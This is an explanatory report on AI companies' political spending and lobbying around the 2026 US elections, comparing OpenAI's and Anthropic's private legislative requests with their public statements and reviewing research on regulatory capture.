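A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two days after the 2026 elections, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some headlines used a much larger figure that included cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the two industries' combined spending at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto.

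Two opposing networks dominated the federal spending. Both announced their own fundraising totals, which Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Meta paid for separate committees and later took some of its money back, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which relies on reporting by The New York Times.

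| Network | Main known funders | Money | General aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | More than $140 million raised by April 2026, including affiliates; just over $20 million left after the election | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, $20 million by June 2026; others mostly unnamed | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 | Stronger safeguards |
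| Meta's four super PACs | Meta | $65 million committed, $25 million refunded | Candidates friendly to AI |

Meta's committees were particularly active in states considering AI laws or pauses on data centre construction, so much of their spending probably falls outside the $79 million. Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups in California legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

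The announced totals are hard to check. Leading the Future's $140 million includes its affiliates, but its three super PACs had raised only $75.8 million by July, according to the tracker run by White's newsletter, Citation Needed. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliate that doesn't have to name its donors, could account for much of the difference. Some of the difference may also be money that was pledged but not received, since Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift.

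Super PACs have to report their spending much faster than lobbyists do. PaidForPolitics' *Late money* explains that groups must report spending of $10,000 or more on a federal race within 48 hours, and spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours in the last 20 days before an election. They also have to say whether the money is for or against the candidate, whereas no federal lobbying form requires OpenAI or Meta to say that it opposes a bill.

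Donors' names can take longer to become public. Under the schedule on the standard form, such as VPAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), committees that file quarterly have until 15 July to report for April to June. They also file shortly before an election, but a donation in the last days of a campaign may not be disclosed until after the vote. In July the tracker showed that Public First's super PACs had spent $20.8 million but raised only $9.2 million, probably because the committees had reported their spending before the donations that paid for it.

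Super PACs don't have to report anything about legislation, so readers have to infer donors' goals from which candidates the PACs support or oppose. The clearest example is the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future's donors probably disliked the RAISE Act, but the spending doesn't show which parts they objected to. The election result adds little evidence, because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

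The advertisements reveal even less. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The pro-Gober advertising did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so viewers would have had to look up the super PAC to learn its position on AI legislation.

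Even the spending reports may not show who received the money. The Campaign Legal Center, a group that advocates stricter election rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission in May 2026 about Leading the Future's two party arms. It alleged that more than 90 percent of each arm's spending had gone to two Delaware companies whose official addresses were mail centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

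### OpenAI and its president's donations

Some observers call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC because the Brockmans are among its biggest donors. On 1 June 2026, OpenAI rejected this in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, writing that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It said it had not given money to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations.

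OpenAI's employees are entitled to spend their own money on politics, and the company shouldn't have to answer for every donation they make. Personal donations are harder to separate from the company when the donor is a co-founder who helps run it and the donations concern laws that would regulate it. Still, such donations don't show that OpenAI chose Leading the Future's targets.

The denial also does not cover donations to advocacy nonprofits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among the developers and individuals who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI gave only to a nonprofit, or if the report counted gifts from OpenAI's executives as the company's own.

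OpenAI asked people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly. Disclosure of lobbying positions would make that easier. If Leading the Future attacked a legislator over a bill, readers could check whether OpenAI had filed in support of the same bill, though they still couldn't tell whether the Brockmans agreed with the company.

### Nonprofits and advertising campaigns

Many American advocacy groups are 501(c)(4) nonprofits, a category named after a section of the tax code. They can campaign on policy without naming their donors. They can also give money to super PACs, which then report the nonprofit as the donor.

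Transformer, an AI policy publication, calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that one of these groups, Public First Action, had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. Anthropic had publicly announced a $20 million gift to the group but barred it from using the money to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from others. The restriction has a limited effect because if Anthropic pays for the group's research and policy advertising, the group can spend more of its other income on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the Public First network.

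Transformer noted that Leading the Future named all the donors to its super PAC. That openness doesn't extend to Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign for the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states. Federal records showed that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. The following August it had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future would have to report any further gifts it made, but the public has no right to learn who else contributed.

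The group says that more than 500,000 people have joined its "grassroots" campaign. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimated from Google's and Meta's advertising records that the group spent $500,000 to $600,000 on adverts to attract them. Some adverts told viewers that "Congress must act now" or asked them to support a national standard, but the group had not explained in any detail what the standard should contain. A letter it wrote for supporters to send to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Lobbyists could therefore argue for a weak federal safety law using a list that includes people who signed up hoping for a strict one.

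Advertising records can show a group's position when its campaign names a bill. Lima-Strong found that the American Innovators Network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital adverts about California politics, and that over two dozen of them attacked AB 1064. Anyone could read the group's position in Meta's advertising library. But the federal definition of lobbying excludes appeals to the public, so a similar campaign against a bill in Congress need not appear in an LD-2 report.

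Sometimes the organisation itself is hard to identify. Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, also ran the Digital First Project, which submitted a comment on the federal AI Action Plan. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that this supposed nonprofit was not a separate legal entity. Officials and the public could read what it asked for without knowing who had paid for the request.

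### The trip to Austin

In May 2026 a technology industry nonprofit, the ITI Institute, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The aides met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and aides to two leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026).

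Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from passing new AI regulations for three years and require large developers to undergo independent safety audits twice a year. The ITI Institute's parent body, the Information Technology Industry Council, praised the draft and said it wanted to work with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation".

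The timing is weak evidence that the trip changed the bill, though it looks bad. The draft was 269 pages long, so most of it was presumably written before the aides left for Austin. The trip may have had more effect on later amendments, because the aides' committees and offices would help decide which ones to accept. Companies that wanted changes had spent three days with the aides, while most of the bill's critics had to ask for a meeting.

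House aides must report a privately funded trip within 15 days of returning, including the sponsor, the cost and the itinerary. These reports are due sooner than the quarterly lobbying report, the LD-2, and unlike the LD-2 they name the officials. But the aides don't have to record what anyone asked them for. If a Google lobbyist on a trip to Austin asked an aide to keep the ban on state AI laws, Google's quarterly report would show neither the request nor where it was made. Requiring developers to disclose their requests could fill this gap if the requirement covered conversations as well as documents.

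### Would a stricter rule push lobbying elsewhere?

If developers had to disclose their direct requests, some would have a reason to seek influence in other ways, though there is little evidence on how many would. Sledge writes that the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC "moved its spending underground" before the 2026 elections. This shows an organisation can respond to unwelcome attention by making its spending less visible. But the money was for elections, and AIPAC was not reacting to a new lobbying disclosure rule.

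The AI industry's behaviour in 2026 is also ambiguous. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and observers told him that public hostility to AI had made the groups cautious. Build American AI announced its large data centre campaign two months after the New York primary. The timing might suggest a move from named to unnamed donors, but the nonprofit had existed since the previous autumn and was starting a new super PAC at the same time. Meta took back $25 million, and its spokesperson described the refunds only as "adjustments".

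Colorado is a better comparison because its lobbyists already have to report their positions. Google, Meta and Amazon still lobbied on the state's AI Act in their own names, so the rule did not stop them from lobbying directly, though they may have lobbied less openly than they would have without it. Few companies would go to much trouble to avoid having their position listed as "amending". A duty to publish the amendments they propose would give them a much stronger reason to avoid lobbying in their own names.

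Election spending and advertising are poor substitutes for a detailed request. A donation may make a legislator more willing to listen, but someone still has to explain that the company wants 30 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. A trade association can do this almost as well as the company can, so a rule that covered only frontier developers would probably shift much of their detailed lobbying to associations.

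The drawback of lobbying through an association is that its members have to agree on what to ask for. Anthropic praised the independent model reviews proposed in Massachusetts, while OpenAI and Google opposed them. An association representing all three could hardly have lobbied for what each wanted, so at least some would have had to make their own case.

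## Whether public statements and private requests differ

Two documents allow a direct comparison between what an AI developer asked officials for and what it said in public. TIME obtained a paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in 2022, and Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026. Both companies asked for weaker rules than most people would have expected from their public statements. The evidence about other developers is mainly claims from unnamed people.

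### What counts as a difference

A private request can differ from a public statement in several ways, some much more serious than others. The table uses the imaginary Bill 210, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

| Type of difference | What Company A says in public | What Company A asks for in private |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The 72-hour deadline is right | Delete the deadline |
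| Omission of an unpopular request | It supports the bill but wants a clearer definition of "incident" | The clearer definition, and immunity from lawsuits |
| General support with specific weakening | AI needs strong regulation | 30 days instead of 72 hours |
| Change of mind | In March, 72 hours is workable | In September, 30 days |

A contradiction is the easiest to recognise, because nobody has to decide what a "strong" rule is. It is much harder to judge a company that supports regulation in general but asks to weaken specific provisions. Company A and a critic may sincerely disagree about whether a 30-day deadline is strong regulation or useless. A change of mind is not deceptive in itself, but it becomes misleading if the company keeps repeating the old statement.

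To tell whether a company's public statements and private requests differ, a reader needs dated documents about the same provision. A speech about AI regulation in general will rarely contradict a letter about one clause of a law, even if the two seem inconsistent. A company's positions would also differ if it asked for stricter rules in private than it would defend in front of its investors.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

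In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials at the European Commission and the Council of the EU a seven-page paper on the proposed AI Act. The public learned of it only in June 2023, from Perrigo's article in TIME. The Act would impose strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models did not belong in that category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, though it accepted that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes.

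OpenAI also recommended deleting a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. It suggested relying instead on a separate duty to label AI-generated content.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He then toured world capitals and repeatedly called for global regulation.

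These positions don't contradict each other. Altman wanted licences for models above some level of capability, and OpenAI's paper was about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which he would probably have placed below that level. He also openly criticised the EU's law. In London that May he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat. The paper expressed general support while seeking to weaken specific provisions. People who heard Altman's speeches would not have guessed that OpenAI had asked the EU to drop a clause covering its own products.

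OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had requested the paper, that it had commented on the draft Act at the time, and that the Act had since changed substantially. It also said it supported the EU's goal of making AI tools safe. This reasonably explains why OpenAI wrote the paper, but the company did not dispute what it had asked for.

A change of mind may explain some of the gap. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, so Altman had new reasons to worry by the time he spoke to the Senate. But OpenAI could have said so if it had come to regret its advice to the EU.

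The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, gave OpenAI most of what it had requested on classification. General-purpose models are not high-risk by default, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use, such as recruitment or exam grading. The law omits the amendment OpenAI disliked and includes the labelling duty. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties group, when she reviewed the paper for TIME in 2023.

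The law also contains duties that OpenAI's paper had not proposed. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported creating a separate category for such models.

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI caused. Google and Microsoft had argued for much the same treatment of general-purpose systems and had far more experience lobbying in Brussels. Three months after the paper, the Council's negotiating position of December 2022 would still have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, so OpenAI had evidently not persuaded every government.

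### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's case allows a closer comparison, because the company published a detailed proposal on the same subject in June 2026, a few months before the leak. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends duties for frontier developers and powers for governments. In an accompanying essay, Amodei described it as "a legislative proposal on frontier model testing".

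On 16 October Politico published the draft bill. It is 37 pages long, was last edited on 29 September, and has a header marking it privileged and confidential, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). The findings section is empty, and several penalties and time limits are blank or are figures in brackets. Anthropic's name does not appear in the text, but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting.

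| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | The same computing threshold and a $500 million revenue test | Little or none |
| Size of harm | "Significant death, injury, or damage", defined in line with California's SB 53 | Over $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | None |
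| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale | Narrower |
| Who can block it | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks; no other agency | More restrictive |
| Outside evaluators | Official standards and possibly licences; funding that keeps them independent of any one developer | They register with Commerce and certify themselves; developers may pay them | Weaker |
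| State laws | Congress should override them only if the federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Override without the condition |

Anthropic's private request matched its public one on the size of harm. The private request's figures of $1 billion and 50 casualties featured in headlines such as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The public framework gives no figures, but in a footnote Anthropic recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with the one in SB 53, which uses the same two numbers. Anyone who thinks the threshold is too high could have argued that in June, after following up the footnote.

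The word "imminent" is a bigger change. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon with a year of work. The framework would let the agency act on a finding of significant risk, but under the draft a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent. The list of dangers is also shorter. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) lists three risks that could justify blocking a model: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model that evades its developer's controls. In June Anthropic had included a fourth, AI that automates research and development in ways that make the other three worse.

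The draft also appears to drop the procedural grounds for blocking a model. Under the framework, an agency could seek to stop a developer from releasing further models if the developer had skipped a required evaluation or given the evaluator too little time or access. According to Politico, the draft allows a block only in the case of imminent catastrophe. A developer that obstructed its evaluator might therefore be fined but keep its model on the market.

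Anthropic had already listed court enforcement among several possible safeguards against government overreach, so involving a judge is consistent with its earlier position, but the details differ. In June it suggested that the agency might be limited to acting on specific violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and barred from relying on its own assessment. The draft instead requires Commerce to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. If Commerce wins, the first suspension lasts 45 days.

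Evaluators would assess a developer every 180 days, about as often as the framework requires risk reports. The draft lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out payment for a favorable result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic had described this danger in June as "evaluator shopping". It had suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, with funding from the government or a common industry fund. According to Hashim, the draft sets no standards for evaluators and gives Commerce no power to add any later.

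The draft comes closest to contradicting the framework on preemption. Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not override state law unless it enacted a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Anthropic's announcement of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, repeats the condition more briefly. The draft overrides state laws but leaves out several of those measures.

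Anthropic could answer that the framework was a set of options, since it told policymakers that they could mix and match the blocking powers and safeguards, and could begin with a lighter approach. That is a fair defence of a cautious bill, but not of one that also overrides state law, because the condition refers to the strongest options.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July after releasing a discussion draft in June. Hashim points out that both texts would override state laws on frontier AI, such as those of California, New York and Illinois, while sparing laws on child safety. He mainly objects that Anthropic's draft offers less in return. It lacks the FRONTIER Act's licensing requirements for evaluators. Without them, Charlie Bullock of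 LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

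Hashim credits the draft with better rules on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic had therefore dropped automated research only from the grounds for blocking a model, not from the whole bill.

Anthropic first replied that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which it had been advocating to lawmakers since June. That description is accurate for the choice of subjects and the harm threshold, but it overstates the match on evaluators and the override of state law. The spokesperson also called the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

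Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a fuller answer a few days later, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. He said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He also conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. He said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

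Cimino conceded less on the power to halt a model. He called that power substantial and said courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever used the power. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about abuse because the government had imposed export controls that summer that shut down two of its most advanced models. Mowshowitz accepts that the government might abuse such a power but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. In his view, officials must be able to take down a dangerous model at once and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents cannot be undone.

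Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. This is hard to reconcile with Politico's report that the text prohibits any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development or use. Perhaps an export control doesn't count as a suspension, but a company whose models had gone offline because of one might be expected to include that distinction in its draft.

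The company's account changed again on 7 December, when Amodei responded to criticism from Bullock. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation and now had to be judged by their actions. Amodei said the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) adds that he took responsibility for two mistakes: the team had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and had written the preemption clause too broadly. It also reports that he had not read the text himself, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill.

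This may well be true, but it fits poorly with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the policies in the draft. A congressional aide who received the text in September could not have known that the chief executive would later describe it as less than a first draft, and would have taken it as a request from Anthropic.

### Claims without documents

Writers on AI safety forums have claimed for years that developers are more hostile to regulation in private than in public. Some cite people who would not go on the record. They may have good reason, since a legislative aide could lose access or a job for describing a private meeting. But readers can't tell whether several posts rely on separate witnesses or repeat the same story.

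A claim from an anonymous source can still be credible. Politico's Anthropic story relied on three unnamed people, but it was credible because Politico also had the document and the company confirmed it. The forum claims include no bill, clause or date that anyone could check.

Press reports from unnamed sources are usually more specific, but they can be just as hard to interpret. In October 2026 Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that disagreements with Anthropic had put on hold an AI bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Politico story, some safety-minded groups were resisting the same negotiations because they wanted a larger role for the government, so Anthropic could have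 been on either side.

Some of this evidence suggests that a developer's private requests match its public statements. Albergotti, a journalist at Semafor, reported from unnamed sources that Anthropic had lobbied Congress against a ban on state AI regulation, which is consistent with what Amodei was arguing publicly in 2025. Readers who discount anonymous claims that make a developer look bad should discount this one equally.

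Amodei has made a similar claim about his competitors under his own name. In his December post he wrote that all the big companies had intensely disliked California's SB 1047, far more than they disliked legislation in general. He was closely involved in the negotiations. By his own account he drafted several possible structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor to repeat the company's position. But he runs a rival of those companies, and he gave no example of what any of them had said. Google and OpenAI had opposed the bill openly, so for them the claim would show at most that their opposition was stronger in private. It would show a larger difference for Meta, which had registered only "concerns".

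### Innocent explanations

A company's private requests can differ from its public statements through ordinary lobbying, without bad faith. Negotiators often ask for something other than what they most want. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any AI law that did not constrain regulation at the state or federal level. If Anthropic believed that no bill could pass without preemption, it might have offered a broad version to start a conversation. A company can also publicly support a law's goals while privately trying to remove a clause that creates work without making anyone safer.

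Differences also arise in drafting. A framework can recommend that someone "explore" licensing for evaluators, but a bill either contains a licensing scheme or does not. Lawyers who turn principles into clauses must make many such choices, often faster than their managers can review them. This could explain the overbroad preemption clause, which Anthropic disowned within days. It explains the terms on blocking less well, because Cimino defended the need for a demanding standard after critics had pointed it out.

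A company's statements may also be about different laws. Altman described a licensing agency for future models in the United States, while OpenAI's paper dealt with a European scheme meant mostly for products such as recruitment software. Someone could reasonably want the first and think the second was badly designed. The same applies to the state bills, where Anthropic supported one safety law and its policy lead criticised another.

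These explanations are easier to test when the documents are public. If Anthropic released its revised wording on preemption, for example, readers could see whether it restored the condition from June.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The known documents are not a random sample of private requests, so they cannot show how often developers ask for things that conflict with their public statements. People leak documents they find shocking, and journalists publish the newsworthy ones. A letter repeating a company's public position would probably remain private.

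Suppose developers make 100 private requests, of which 10 conflict with their public statements. If half of the conflicting requests become public but only one in 30 of the others does, journalists will have five conflicting requests and three consistent ones. About 63 percent of the requests they see will conflict with public statements, compared with 10 percent of all requests.

More generally, let *d* be the share of requests that conflict, *p* the chance that a conflicting request becomes public, and *q* the same chance for a consistent one. The share of conflicting requests among the public documents is then

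*dp* / (*dp* + (1 − *d*)*q*).

Observers can count the documents, but they can't calculate *d* because they don't know *p* or *q*. The error could make companies look worse or better. If lobbyists make their most embarrassing requests by phone, *p* could be smaller than *q*, and the public documents would make the industry look more consistent than it is.

Freedom-of-information requests have a similar problem, because journalists choose which companies to ask about and are likely to choose famous ones that have called for regulation. The requests also don't cover Congress, so Anthropic's draft became public only because someone leaked it.

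The comparison also exposes companies to more criticism the more they publish. Anthropic's critics could compare its draft, clause by clause, with the detailed framework the company had released in June. Nobody can do the same for xAI, which has taken no public position on most of the safety bills. A company that says little, or says only that it favours "innovative and competitive" regulation, can ask for almost anything in private without contradicting itself.

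The two documents show that a developer's public statements can leave out some of its requests, even when those statements are long and specific. In June 2026, OpenAI asked to be judged by what it says and does publicly, but a voter who judged it that way in 2022 would not have known that it was asking the EU to delete a clause. The documents are not enough to show that developers usually say one thing and request another, or that Anthropic and OpenAI do so more than Google, Meta or xAI.

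## What research on regulatory capture says about disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked officials for weaker rules than their public statements suggested, but a company can get a weaker rule without regulatory capture. Research on regulatory capture explains what else capture requires. Other studies test whether lobbying changes laws and whether stricter lobbying rules help, but they don't isolate the effect of requiring companies to disclose their positions.

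### What counts as capture

Modern research on regulatory capture grew out of the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it and that the rules mainly serve its interests. Stigler thought most industries would prefer barriers to new competitors over cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to share the subsidies. For example, the board that regulated American airlines had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The idea of regulatory capture is now closely associated with the article, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

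Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern is consistent with railways and farmers lobbying for their own interests. But the figures don't show who asked for what, and states with poor roads had a good public reason to keep heavy trucks off them.

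*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the theories and evidence, gives two definitions of capture. The broad one, which Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*, covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. The narrow one covers only regulated monopolies that manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The narrow definition leaves out most lobbying on AI bills, while the broad one would include a developer that helped a legislature fix a mistake.

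Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss proposed an intermediate definition. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, it requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly favours the industry over the public interest, and that it does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

Suppose Company A lobbies on an imaginary Bill 210, and the legislature then extends the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 30 days. To call this capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a critic would have to show that Company A wanted the change, that its lobbying caused it, that 30 days is worse for the public, and that this was part of a pattern. Disclosing the company's requests would settle the first point. It would help with the second if the dates showed that legislators favoured 72 hours until Company A wrote to them. It would not settle the third,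 because Company A's engineers might be right that 72 hours is too short.

Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could judge the public interest by the aims Congress has written into law. This test would work for an agency that enforced a safety law too leniently. It is much less useful for a bill, because the bill's aims are part of what the companies are lobbying about.

### Why an industry's success is not proof

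*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that people diagnose capture far too readily. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, although Olney was only making a prediction.

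In 1927 the U.S. Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. A study described by Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, found essentially no evidence that the stations' quiet influence was responsible, as historians had often claimed. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and improved reception. A register of every group's position would have made the historians' mistake less likely, because it would have shown that the stations' opponents on other issues agreed with them on this one.

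Complexity can also make honest regulation look captured. Officials who need technical information from companies may write rules that suit those companies, even if they are trying to serve the public. This could easily happen with AI, where developers know much more than legislators about their own models. California dropped independent audits from SB 53 after opponents objected, and the published record isn't enough to tell whether legislators gave in to pressure or accepted a good argument.

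### Weak rules and rules that keep out rivals

Stigler was mostly interested in regulation that protected established firms from new competitors. Moss and Carpenter call this entry-barrier capture and distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which companies weaken, avoid or repeal rules that protect the public. They think corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common, since much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and applies across industries.

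People worry about both kinds in AI. Dickinson, a law professor who is sceptical of new technology laws, argues that large companies promote their own internal practices as standards because they know smaller rivals will struggle to meet them. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would formalise what leading developers already did. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law would do little to keep out start-ups. It could still hurt a smaller rival about to cross the threshold.

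Position labels do a poor job of revealing entry-barrier capture, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would file "support". Corrosive capture is easier to see, at least when a company openly files "oppose".

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Let *B* be a regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the harm that capture does to it, and *η* the smallest net benefit that would justify having the regulation at all. Capture is strong if

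*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*,

provided that the regulation would have been worth having without it. Suppose an AI safety law would prevent $100 million of harm a year at a cost of $40 million, and that any net benefit is enough to justify it, so *η* is zero. If lobbying weakens the law so that it prevents $30 million less harm, the law is still worth $30 million a year and capture is weak. If lobbying removes $70 million of the benefit, the law does $10 million more harm than good and capture is strong.

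A legislature should repeal a strongly captured law if it can't repair it, but a weakly captured law is still better than no law. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare. If they are right, knowing which company asked for which clause would be useful, because legislators could repair the clause and keep the law.

### What AI policy experts said

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts about how industry influences American policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and the experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. The researchers showed each expert a list of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most for AI.

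| Method of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for a university's research centre |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information about how a company trained a model |

Most interviewees didn't think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about the extent of its influence. Most feared that capture would lead to rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said the idea of regulatory barriers made no sense for companies that spend a billion dollars training a model.

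These numbers measure how many experts were worried about each method, not how often it works. The list that Wei and colleagues showed the experts may have prompted some answers. They chose not to contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so nobody lobbying for such a company could dispute the account. The interviews took place before most of the fight over SB 1047, and only four experts called donations and gifts an important method. More would probably do so after the AI industry's election spending in 2026.

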